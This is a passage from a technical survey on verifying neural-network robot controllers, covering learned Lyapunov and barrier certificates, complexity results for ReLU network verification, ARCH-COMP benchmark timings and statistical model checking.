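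Disturbances can push V up again. In their May 2026 tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues handle this by letting the disturbance add at most v to V at each step, after the usual decrease. If κ = 0.1 and v = 0.05, a state with V = 0.5 moves to one with V at most 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.5. The robot may never settle exactly at the goal, but it stays in the region where V is at most 0.5.

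### When the disturbances are random

Like reachable sets, these certificates ignore how likely each disturbance is, so a single very unlikely gust that pushes the robot over an edge rules out a proof. The probabilistic version uses a non-negative function V whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. Probability theorists call the resulting sequence of values a supermartingale. For a guarantee of 95%, the conditions are:

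- V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere.
- V(x) ≤ 1 on every initial state.
- V(x) ≥ 20 on every unsafe state.
- From every state with V(x) ≤ 20, the average of V over the possible next states is at most V(x).

To derive the 95% figure, let q be the probability that V reaches 20 by time t, and freeze the value of V in each run when it first reaches 20. The average of V over all runs starts at 1 or less and never rises, so it is at most 1 at time t. The frozen runs contribute at least 20q to this average, and the others contribute at least 0, so 20q ≤ 1 and q is at most 5%. This bound holds for every t, so the chance of ever becoming unsafe is also at most 5%.

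Suppose a robot stands on a long platform, five metres from the edge. At each step, a gust moves it one metre towards the edge with probability 1/3, and otherwise its controller moves it one metre away. Let V be 1 at the start, double with every metre towards the edge and halve with every metre away from it. The expected next value is 1/3 × 2V + 2/3 × V/2 = V, so V never rises in expectation. At the edge V is 2⁵ = 32, so the robot falls with probability at most 1/32, or about 3%. This bound is exact. No ordinary barrier certificate exists here, because five gusts in a row would take the robot to the edge.

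If there is a wall behind the robot's starting point, the robot stays where it is when it tries to back away from there. The expected next value at the wall is then 1/3 × 2V + 2/3 × V, which is more than V, so the proof fails. It has to fail, because a robot confined to five metres of platform will eventually meet five gusts in a row and be pushed off the edge. Unlimited-time guarantees for randomly disturbed robots therefore often include a target, such as a charging dock, at which the run ends.

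### Training the controller and the certificate together

Researchers train a second network to represent V because nobody can write it down by hand for a neural controller. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first method for general nonlinear systems that proves, with no time limit, that a robot reaches a target and avoids unsafe states with at least a chosen probability p. V must be at least 1/(1 − p) in unsafe states and must fall by a fixed amount on average at each step until the robot reaches the target. The group's earlier supermartingales could prove only that a system reaches its target with probability 1, and did not handle unsafe states.

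The method works as a loop:

1. An ordinary DRL algorithm trains the controller.
2. A learner trains the network for V on a set of sample states, with a penalty wherever a condition fails. After the first round, it adjusts the controller as well.
3. A verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space.
4. If the check fails, the learner adds the offending states to its training data and the loop repeats, until a proof succeeds or the time runs out.

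Žikelić and colleagues used networks with two layers of 128 neurons and a three-hour time limit. They compared their method with an extension of the earlier method, which learns V for reaching the target and only then derives a safety bound from it.

| Task | Safety considered afterwards | Safety included in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear system with two variables | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
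| Avoiding two obstacles | no proof | 90.4% |

These are the highest probabilities for which a proof succeeded, so the true probabilities may be higher. A guarantee of 90% allows one failure in ten runs, which is too many for most robots.

A second experiment is closer to the case where an engineer already has a controller. Žikelić and colleagues trained controllers for only 20 rounds instead of 100, then searched for a certificate without changing them, and found none for any of the three tasks. When the loop could also adjust the controller, it reached 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacle task, but still failed on the pendulum. The method is thus better at producing a controller it can certify than at certifying an existing one.

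In 2024, Yang and colleagues reduced the computation needed for training by searching for violations with a fast gradient-based method and running a full verifier only on the finished networks, rather than in every round. They also dropped the assumption that the controller receives the full state. Their pendulum controller receives only the angle, and another network, called an observer, estimates the rest. The certificate then has to cover both the true state and the estimation error, which doubles the pendulum's two variables to four. The motor supplies only a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontally. Yang and colleagues obtained the first verified neural controllers and observers of this kind, for the pendulum and for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions. However, their proofs allow for uncertainty only in the initial state, so they don't cover noisy sensors.

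### Checking on a grid or with a network verifier

Žikelić and colleagues check the expected decrease on a grid. This is sound because of a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how quickly a function can change. If every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, and the quantity to check changes by at most K per unit of distance, it is enough for V to fall by more than τK on average at every grid point. They compute

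K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1),

where L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the physics and the controller.

With L_V = 10, L_f = 1 and L_π = 2, K is 40, and τ = 0.001 gives a margin of 0.04. If each state variable ranges from −1 to 1, the grid needs about 4 million points for two variables and about 256 trillion for four.

Proving a higher probability also requires a finer grid. For 95%, V must rise from 1 to 20 between the initial and the unsafe states. For 99.99%, it must reach 10,000 over the same distance, so it must be about 500 times as steep somewhere. Keeping the margin τK the same then takes more than 250,000 times as many grid points in two dimensions.

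The grid check can also reject a valid certificate. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) notes this for grid checks of contraction metrics, which certify that any two runs converge towards each other. In the example above, a V that falls by 0.03 everywhere is valid but does not meet the margin of 0.04. Halving τ fixes this but requires four times as many points.

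Network verifiers use branch-and-bound instead of a uniform grid, so they need small regions only where the condition holds by a narrow margin. Lyapunov conditions are always hard to verify near the goal, because V and its decrease both shrink to zero there, so Yang and colleagues made their verifier split the box at the goal. For continuous time, Li and colleagues leave out a small region around the goal and prove that the robot enters it in finite time and stays there.

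Another option is dReal, a general-purpose solver for logical formulas with nonlinear functions, which still works for small problems. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses it to certify a controller that holds an iron ball in the air with a magnet, a system with three state variables. In that study, V decreases over a larger region than the proof can certify.

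*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) compares dReal with bound propagation on the same trained barrier networks. The experiments ran on a desktop computer with an old graphics card. The table has one row for each of the six benchmarks.

| Layer sizes | Bound propagation | Regions examined | dReal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
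| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | not applicable |

Bound propagation proved all six barriers valid over their whole state space, and was more than 300 times as fast as dReal on the two that dReal could finish. But verification time for networks of the same size ranged from under 2 seconds to 36 minutes, so the system and the shape of the barrier evidently affect it at least as much as the number of neurons does.

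### Proving that a safe action exists

Vertovec and colleagues verify control barrier functions for continuous time. The barrier condition limits how fast the barrier value may move towards the unsafe side, and it only requires that some available action respects this limit. *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) verifies the same kind of function. Such a proof shows that the robot can always stay safe, but a DRL controller might still choose an action that violates the condition. To use the result, an engineer either adds a safety filter that replaces such actions or verifies the condition for the controller's own actions. Li and colleagues give the formula for both cases.

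In continuous time, the robot cannot leave a region without crossing its boundary, so Hu and colleagues check only the boundary. They cover it with small boxes and bound the barrier's rate of change in each. This rate is the product of the barrier network's gradient and the robot's velocity. Earlier methods bounded the two factors separately, which lost the connection between them. Hu and colleagues preserve it by keeping both as linear functions of the state. On several robot models, their method verified 20% more of the boundary than earlier methods, in less total time. The barrier is proven only if the method verifies the entire boundary.

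A digital controller reacts only at intervals, so a robot can cross a boundary that it could not cross if the controller reacted continuously. In discrete time, the check therefore has to cover the interior of the region as well as its boundary.

Hu and colleagues' method works for ReLU networks. The gradient of a smooth network is harder to bound, and much of the recent work addresses this problem. *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the known shape of functions such as tanh to tighten the bounds. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also bounds higher derivatives, which takes slightly more computation per region but leaves far fewer regions to check.

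When random disturbances act in continuous time, the expected change has to be calculated differently. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) introduced a way to train and verify networks for this case. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains the controller and certificate together. Its guaranteed probability is 1 − 1/β, so β = 20 again gives 95%.

### Certificates for thousands of variables

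In a November 2026 paper, Alavi and colleagues certify a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables in 787 seconds. Every variable starts between 0 and π/16, and the proof shows that none ever exceeds π/8. The method took 542 seconds for a traffic network with 1,000 variables.

It works only for monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. Traffic can behave this way, since more cars now do not lead to fewer cars later. If the certificate is monotone too, the worst next state from any box comes from the box's upper corner, so one simulator run can replace a search through the whole box. Alavi and colleagues compared their method with two others on a population model:

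| State variables | Counterexample-guided search | Grid with a Lipschitz constant | Monotone method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 48 s | 86 s | 5.2 s |
| 3 | no result in 12 hours | no result in 12 hours | 6.2 s |
| 100 | no result in 12 hours | out of memory | 10.1 s |

Most robot controllers are not monotone. If a robot has drifted too far to the right, a sensible controller pushes it to the left, so a larger position leads to a smaller velocity. The unsafe states must also have the form "too much of something". An obstacle in the middle of a room doesn't fit this form, because the robot is safe again on the far side. Alavi and colleagues don't test their method on robots, but they note that any system can become part of a larger monotone one. Such constructions typically track a lower and an upper bound for each variable, much like interval arithmetic, so the loose bounds of the previous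 section would probably return.

### Whether certificates only move the problem

Marzari and colleagues write that learned certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". The engineer now has a second network to verify, and must do so over a whole region instead of around the robot's actual path. If the search finds no certificate, the engineer doesn't learn whether the controller is safe. The controller may be unsafe, but it is also possible that the certificate network is too small, training got stuck, or the verifier's bounds are too loose. Žikelić and colleagues' algorithm returns "Unknown" in all these cases. A reachability tool still gives the engineer a proof for the steps before its enclosures became too wide.

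The check covers only one step, whether the robot runs for a minute or a year, and the engineer can choose a certificate that is easy to verify. Nobody has to trust the training process either, because a bad certificate fails the check.

Li and colleagues describe certified training, which includes the verifier's own bounds in the training objective. On the two-dimensional quadrotor, it produced a model that took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks that are positive away from the goal by construction, so the verifier has one fewer condition to check. It then enlarges the certified region without retraining. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains on whole sets of states, so a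 barrier is valid once training converges and needs no separate verification. However, training may not converge, and the networks in the paper's comparison of architectures had only five to ten neurons per hidden layer.

Sometimes an engineer already knows a safe region from the physics and doesn't need to learn a certificate. *Vancomycert* describes VerSAILLE, a method that starts with a set of permitted actions for each state, which a proof assistant has shown to be safe forever. A network verifier then only has to confirm that the controller always picks a permitted action, and the unlimited guarantee applies to the controller too. The method has worked on benchmarks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Someone has to find the safe set and prove it safe first, which is realistic for two aircraft but much harder for a walking robot.

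The number of state variables remains the main obstacle. A four-legged robot with three motors per leg has 12 joint angles and 12 joint speeds, not counting the position and motion of its body. Halving the range of each of these 24 variables once produces almost 17 million regions, more than five times as many as in Vertovec and colleagues' hardest benchmark.

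## Complexity results and benchmark measurements

Every method so far slows down as the network, the horizon or the number of state variables grows. Complexity theory describes how hard the worst cases are, and an annual competition measures how long current tools take on a fixed set of problems. The tools run far faster than the worst case would suggest, but the competition's networks are small and few of them come from DRL.

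### Why verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete

Deciding whether any input in a given region leads a ReLU network to an unsafe output is NP-complete. Every violation has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, but the problem is at least as hard as any other in NP, and no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

Guy Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, but their proof had gaps. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired them. A list of which ReLUs are active, meaning that their input is positive, serves as short evidence that a violating input exists. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can find a violating input for that list or rule one out in polynomial time. Finding the right list is difficult because n undecided neurons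 allow up to 2ⁿ lists.

To show that the problem is hard, the proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle has true-or-false variables and clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to make all the clauses true at once. The network gets one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. The clause above can become

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which is 1 if at least one of its three parts is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the clauses, and the "unsafe" output is a sum equal to the number of clauses. An unsafe input is then a solution to the puzzle, except that inputs such as a = b = 0.5 would also satisfy the clause. To exclude these, the network calculates

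z = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

for each input x, and an output counts as unsafe only if every z is 0. This happens only when every x is exactly 0 or 1. The corresponding part of the 2017 proof let other values through.

Verifying a neural network is NP-hard, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Simplifying the network doesn't help much, since Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output.

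### Counting the unsafe inputs

Counting a neural network's unsafe inputs shows how common they are, which a single counterexample can't. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that this counting is #P-complete when inputs have a fixed number of decimal places. This makes it as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It is also at least as hard as determining whether any unsafe input exists, because a count above zero means that one does.

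The exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a region contains an unsafe input and whether it contains a safe one. If it contains both, the method cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half. This took three to four hours for networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 neurons. It hit the 24-hour limit on all three networks with five inputs.

A randomised version of the method took about two hours for the same five-input networks. Its lower and upper bounds on the share of inputs that lead to an unsafe decision were less than five percentage points apart, with 99% confidence. It took about four hours for networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and put the unsafe share for one of them between 2.35% and 5.22%. This share equals the probability of an unsafe decision only if all inputs in the region are equally likely, which is rarely true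 of a robot's sensor readings.

### From one decision to many

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied a ReLU network whose output becomes its next input, which is a simple closed loop. The question is whether any start in one box leads to another box. The difficulty depends on how the problem specifies the time limit, even if no layer has more than four neurons:

- If the limit is a tally, with one mark per step, the problem is NP-complete.
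- If the limit is an ordinary number, the problem is NEXP-complete, and provably no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Ten more digits multiply the number of steps by ten billion but barely lengthen the problem's description.
- If there is no limit, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every network.

The proof uses a network that simulates a computer. The base-4 digits of the starting state serve as the computer's memory, and the network multiplies by 4 to bring the next digit to the front. Each multiplication also makes the difference between two starting states 4 times larger, so after 50 multiplications the network's behavior depends on differences of about one part in 10³⁰.

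No robot works with that precision. A standard double-precision number holds about 26 digits in base 4, so on an ordinary computer the imitation would break down after about 26 shifts. A good controller also brings different starting states closer together, whereas this network pushes them apart. Bournez and colleagues believe that networks that never enlarge differences are easier to verify over long horizons, but they leave this as an open problem. Undecidability rules out a method that works for every system, but a particular robot can still have a proof for unlimited time, so the result does not conflict with the certificates in the previous section.

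### What the worst case predicts

Because the verification problem is NP-complete, we can expect any verifier to be slow on some networks, however much it improves. We can't infer from this whether a particular trained controller is one of them. The number of undecided neurons is a better guide to that than the total number. The competition's controller for the unicycle car model has 500 ReLU neurons, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ possible activation patterns. When Akinwande and colleagues analysed this system, only seven neurons were undecided in the first pass, leaving at most 128 combinations.

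Bournez and colleagues state that their worst-case analysis does not explain how solvers behave on trained networks. The one practical lesson they draw is that the computation required grows more with the number of layers or steps than with layer width.

Dividing the state space of a 12-variable drone model into ten cells per variable gives 10¹² cells. At a million cells per second, checking them all takes nearly 12 days, and with 20 cells per variable it takes about 130 years. A reachability tool avoids this computation because it doesn't have to cover the whole state space, and one tool verified a 12-variable drone model in 33 seconds.

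### The 2026 competition

That result comes from ARCH-COMP, an annual "friendly competition" whose organisers publish results without ranking the tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's round for neural controllers. Four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax) attempted 12 benchmarks on the same server, with a 64-core processor and almost a terabyte of memory. Each network has at most a thousand neurons and at most five hidden layers.

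The table shows the time each tool needed for a proof on nine of the problems. The number of decisions is how many times the controller acts before the horizon ends.

| Problem | State variables | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
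| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 20 | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | 227 s, smaller initial set | no proof | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no proof | smaller initial set only |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Navigation, trained on sets | 4 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |

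The fourth tool, immrax, verified the cruise control, the set-trained navigation controller and two controllers for the TORA cart.

The results are almost the same as those in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), which covered the same 12 benchmarks on the same hardware and included a fifth tool, NNV. CROWN-Reach took 3,485 seconds for the quadrotor then and 3,466 now. The biggest change is in JuliaReach, whose developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries. The rewrite cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14 but didn't solve any of the open problems.

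### Three hard problems

The quadrotor has to climb to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there until the five-second horizon ends. Its three position and three velocity variables each start between −0.4 and 0.4, and its six angles and rotation rates start at zero. CROWN-Reach cut the initial set into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 subsets and analysed them in parallel.

JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for starting values between −0.004 and 0.004, and that proof took about ten seconds. This range is a hundredth as wide as the full initial set in each of six variables, so covering the full set would take a trillion such proofs, or about 300,000 years on one machine. CORA did not need the trillion cells of the grid argument, but a tool with looser enclosures can need a similar number of proofs.

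In CartPole, the cart must balance its pole and return to the middle of its track. From 8 to 10 seconds, the cart's position and the pole's angle and rotation rate must all stay within 0.001 of zero. The cart may start up to 0.1 from the middle, so the tool has to prove that the range of positions shrinks by a factor of 100. CORA succeeded only when the initial set was reduced to 40% of its width in each of the four variables, which leaves 2.6% of its volume. Covering the full set would take 81 boxes of this size. If each took as long as the first, the proof would take about five hours, but the outer boxes start further from the goal and may be harder to verify.

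No tool has solved the docking problem, even though the spacecraft's motion follows linear equations. CORA and JuliaReach were both inconclusive on the full initial set. The spacecraft's speed must stay below 0.2 + 0.002054d, where d is the distance to the other spacecraft. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear speed limit, the only requirement of its kind in the competition.

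A more specific reason seems to be that the spacecraft can start very close to the speed limit. At the closest starting position, the distance is 99 and the speed limit is 0.403. The fastest start has a speed of 0.396, so the initial set comes within 2% of violating the requirement before the spacecraft has moved. An enclosure that is even slightly too large will then overlap the unsafe states. JuliaReach did prove the requirement after halving the range of starting velocities, which reduces the highest starting speed to 0.198. CORA had another problem that a simpler speed limit would not have fixed. Its enclosures grew out of control over the 40 seconds, even though simulated runs looked stable.

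### Training a controller to be verifiable

In the navigation problem, a robot drives around an obstacle to a goal. Its two controllers are both trained with reinforcement learning and have the same architecture, with two layers of 64 neurons. One is trained with the ordinary method, which updates the weights using single states, while the other is trained with a method that uses a whole set of states around each one.

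CORA verified the set-trained controller 181 times as fast as the ordinary one, for which it had to split the initial set repeatedly. CROWN-Reach was six times as fast on the set-trained controller, which it could verify with 25 subsets instead of 640. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller.

Training on sets can help because it can penalise controllers whose commands vary a lot between neighbouring states. For the robot from the section on reachable sets, whose next position is x + 0.5u, a controller with the command u = −sx varies less when s is smaller, so the penalty favours smaller values of s. Software that stores separate ranges for x and u multiplies the width of its enclosure by 1 + 0.5s at every step. After ten steps, the enclosure is 58 times as wide with s = 1, the value used earlier, but only 2.6 times as wide with s = 0.2.

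A controller that reacts less strongly is easier to enclose but may be sluggish. In the example, the robot covers nine tenths of the distance to its goal within four steps when s = 1, but needs 22 steps when s = 0.2. Some tasks also require strong reactions. For instance, a robot in front of a post has to go left or right, so its command has to change abruptly at some position.

It is unclear whether the navigation robot's performance suffers in this way. Both controllers provably avoid the obstacle and are in the goal region after six seconds. Sasaki and colleagues give no other measure of performance, such as energy use or how close the robot passes to the obstacle.

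Robust training doesn't guarantee that a controller meets its requirement. The double pendulum benchmark has a "less robust" controller and a "more robust" one, which must keep the pendulum's angles and speeds within tighter limits. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took at most six seconds to find a run in which the "more robust" controller violates its limits.

### How the benchmark controllers learned

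Most of the competition's controllers with a documented origin were trained to imitate another controller, typically a model predictive controller, which predicts the robot's motion at every step and chooses the best plan. Imitation was used for cruise control, the unicycle, both pendulums, the airplane, attitude control and one of the three TORA cart controllers. Of the documented controllers, only those for docking and navigation were trained with DRL. Sasaki and colleagues don't say how the controllers for the quadrotor, CartPole, aircraft collision avoidance and the other two TORA tasks were trained.

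The competition therefore includes only three controllers known to have been trained with DRL. The tools verified the two navigation controllers, one of which was trained to be easier to verify, but no tool verified the docking controller on its full initial set. The 33-second quadrotor proof is a good result for neural controllers in general, but it isn't evidence that the tools can verify a drone controller trained with DRL.

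The training method may also affect how long a proof takes. A network trained to imitate a smooth controller will probably be fairly smooth itself. An ordinary DRL reward measures only task performance, so it doesn't penalize commands that change sharply between similar states. In the navigation pair, a change in training alone made a proof 181 times as fast, so DRL controllers could be systematically harder to verify than imitating ones. The competition results can't be used to test this, because no task has both an imitating and a DRL controller of the same size.

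### CLIPPER

Most of the competition's tools analyse the network and the physics with different techniques. CLIPPER, from Akinwande and colleagues, uses bound propagation for both. It works as follows:

1. It joins all the steps up to the horizon into one large calculation. For 50 steps, this contains 50 copies of the controller and the physics.
2. It encloses each nonlinear term of the physics between two surfaces made of flat pieces. It then replaces each surface with a single plane, one below the term and one above it, so that bounds can pass through the physics just as they pass through a neuron.
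3. If the bounds are too loose, it uses branch-and-bound, splitting either a neuron or the range of a state variable, at any time step. It estimates how much each possible split would tighten the final bound and picks the best one.

Most other tools split only the initial set. With the same number of pieces, splitting at later steps as well made the final set 1.4 times smaller by volume for the unicycle but took 25% longer. For attitude control, the final set was 1.7 times smaller and the computation took 15% longer.

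CLIPPER never split a neuron on these benchmarks, because most of the error came from the bounds on the physics. Those bounds are evidently the bottleneck for controllers this small, although that could change with larger networks.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 competition, converted to discrete time, on a desktop computer with a mid-range graphics card. They count ten as solved, compared with eight for CORA, seven for immrax and four for CROWN-Reach. However, four of the 12 requirements are false in discrete time, and for these "solved" means only that the tool computed reachable sets. CLIPPER did so for all four and CORA for three. The other eight requirements are true, as far as random tests show:

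| Problem (discrete time) | CLIPPER | CORA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.5 s | 60 s |
| TORA, first controller | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Attitude control | 3.5 s | inconclusive |
| Unicycle | 79 s | 13 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 865 s | 265 s |
| Navigation, trained on sets | 106 s | 7.4 s |
| Quadrotor | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | inconclusive | inconclusive |

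CLIPPER proved six requirements and CORA five. CORA was faster on the three driving problems, probably because CLIPPER stores its reachable sets as axis-aligned boxes, which causes the wrapping effect when the robot turns. CLIPPER's advantage is much larger over the older solvers that encode the whole problem as a mixed-integer program. The faster of these took 3,941 seconds for the unicycle, 50 times as long as CLIPPER.

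### Why the quadrotor results differ

CORA verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds in the competition, but both CORA and CROWN-Reach were inconclusive on it in Akinwande and colleagues' tests. The competition and those tests used different models, so CLIPPER's failure on the quadrotor doesn't show that it is weaker than these tools.

In the competition, the physics runs in continuous time and the controller updates its command at fixed intervals. Akinwande and colleagues used Euler's method, which holds speeds and accelerations constant during each step. This can change the motion considerably. The TORA cart is attached to a wall by a spring, and without its motor it would swing back and forth by the same distance forever. With Euler steps of 0.5 seconds, each step enlarges the swing by a factor of √1.25, or about 1.12, so it roughly triples after ten steps.

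This probably explains why two TORA controllers provably reach their goal in the competition but miss it in discrete time. For the remaining TORA controller, the paper's appendix lists a step of one second. With that step, the cart would leave the permitted range at the third step whatever the controller did, so the successful proofs presumably used a shorter step.

Whether the single pendulum's controller meets its requirement depends on how the model treats time. Three tools in the competition proved that it does. But immrax, which models the controller as reacting continuously, found a violation, and the requirement also fails in the discrete-time version. These results can all be correct because they apply to different models. An engineer should therefore choose the model that matches the robot's actual control cycle, usually one with continuous physics and commands that change at fixed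 intervals.

Nobody has yet shown what makes the discrete-time version of the quadrotor benchmark harder to verify. The coarser physics may make the motion less stable or amplify the errors in the enclosures. The two versions were also run on different computers.

### What makes a proof expensive

Splitting the initial set takes much more computation when there are more state variables. CROWN-Reach split the ranges of four of the quadrotor's six varying starting values. Splitting all six into eight parts each would produce 262,144 subsets and take about ten days at the same speed. But the number of variables doesn't determine the difficulty on its own. CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor without trouble but needed a smaller initial set for the four-variable CartPole.

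Among the networks in the competition, size is a poor predictor of verification time. Three tools verified the unicycle's 500-neuron controller in 7 to 11 seconds, but CORA needed 412 seconds for the ordinary navigation controller, which has 128 neurons in its hidden layers. The competition provides no evidence about networks with many thousands of neurons in a closed loop.

Control frequency and time horizon together determine the number of decisions, and the verification software adds some error at each one. CartPole's controller makes 50 decisions per second, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this is why most tools fail on it. Suppose a robot's motion halves the width of the reachable set every second, while simplifying the set after each decision widens it by 2%. After ten seconds, the set shrinks to less than 1% of its original width at 10 decisions per second, but grows to 19 times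 that width at 50 per second, because the set has less time to shrink between decisions.

A longer horizon is less of a problem if the set shrinks overall. At 10 decisions per second, this robot's set would keep shrinking for as long as the analysis ran.

JuliaReach's quadrotor and docking proofs and CORA's CartPole proof all depended on a smaller initial set. Run times are therefore hard to interpret unless the initial set is also reported.

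Requirements with small margins take more computation to verify, as the docking problem shows. The unicycle reaches its goal region only at the very end of its ten seconds, so JuliaReach had to split the initial set into 21 boxes to enclose the final states tightly enough. False requirements are usually the quickest to settle, because one violating run disproves them. The airplane has 12 state variables, as many as the quadrotor, but three tools found a violation in two to seven seconds.

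These causes are hard to separate because most of the benchmarks differ in several ways at once. The navigation pair is the only one that differs in a single factor, the training method. To measure the effect of control frequency, for example, the organisers could run CartPole at 10, 25 and 50 decisions per second with controllers of the same size.

A walking robot such as ANYmal would be difficult to verify for several of these reasons at once. Its controller makes up to four times as many decisions per episode as CartPole's, its legs alone have twice as many state variables as the quadrotor, and its feet repeatedly hit the ground, which none of the 12 benchmarks includes.

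## Sampling with statistical confidence bounds

A walking robot's motion is hard to bound with reachable sets but easy to simulate. Statistical model checking simulates many independent runs of the closed loop and reports the fraction that violate the property, with an error margin and a confidence level. It requires only a simulator and a probability distribution over starting states and disturbances.

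### How many runs are enough

Suppose a controller fails with unknown probability p, and a share p̂ of n independent runs fail. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample is misleading:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ gives n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, that is ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. If 200 of them fail, the 95% confidence interval for p is about 0.1% to 2.1%. Raising the confidence to 99% takes 26,492 runs, but narrowing the margin to 0.001 at 95% confidence takes 1.84 million.

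The formula does not include the number of state variables, so a cart with four variables and a legged robot with dozens need the same number of runs, although each run of the legged robot takes longer to simulate.

A margin of 0.01 is too wide for failures much rarer than 1%. The bound is tighter if no run fails. A controller with failure probability p completes n runs without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This is below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate upper bound on p with 95% confidence. Showing that a controller fails less than once in a million runs therefore takes about three million runs without a failure. With the 40-second episodes of the ANYmal simulations, that is 3.8 years of simulated walking. A simulator that runs 4,000 copies of the robot in real time would need about eight hours.

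A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so one fall in three million runs leaves the claim unsupported. The engineer also has to fix the number of runs in advance and count every attempt. Showing that the failure rate is below 5%, for example, takes 59 clean runs. Suppose the engineer retrains the controller whenever a run fails. If 20 successive versions all fail 5% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes.

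### Racetrack

COOL-MC stores every state that the robot can reach. In 2020, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues introduced deep statistical model checking, which avoids this. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) explains that the method simulates an MDP and queries the trained network for an action at each step. The network can be a black box, but someone still has to write a formal, executable model of the task.

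The test case was Racetrack, in which a vehicle on a grid must reach a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step the controller can change the vehicle's speed by one unit in any direction, and the change fails with probability 0.2, as on a slippery road. Gros and colleagues estimated the probability of a crash when starting from each square of three maps, to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. The probability was mostly below 10% on the smallest map but exceeded 50% over large areas of the other two.

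The results also revealed faults that did not show up in the training curves. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, one controller's average reward rose slightly, but its chance of reaching the goal from an area near the start fell below 25%. On a ring-shaped track, a controller always trained from the starting line learned only the lower route and was useless in the upper half.

Gros and colleagues then enlarged one track until the MDP had almost 150 million states, about 50 times as many as the model on which COOL-MC ran out of memory on a laptop. The number of runs per starting square hardly changed, but the time per square grew in proportion to the size of the map because each run took more steps. Half-trained controllers needed the most runs, since controllers that nearly always crash or nearly always succeed give more consistent results. Later work used such crash maps to focus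 further training on areas where the controller performed poorly.

### Reachable sets from sampled runs

Sampled runs can also produce a reachable set that holds with a stated probability. One way is conformal prediction:

1. Fit a model that predicts the robot's path.
2. Collect separate calibration runs and score each one by its largest deviation from the prediction at any step.
3. Choose one of the highest scores as a threshold, and enclose the predicted path in a tube of that width.

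*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that 59 calibration runs are enough to construct, with 95% confidence, a tube that contains at least 95% of future runs. The threshold is the largest of the 59 scores. It could be too low only if all 59 runs missed the worst 5% of cases, which happens with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. This is the same calculation as the 3/n rule. The guarantee assumes nothing about the shape of the noise, but the calibration runs and future runs must be independent draws from the same distribution.

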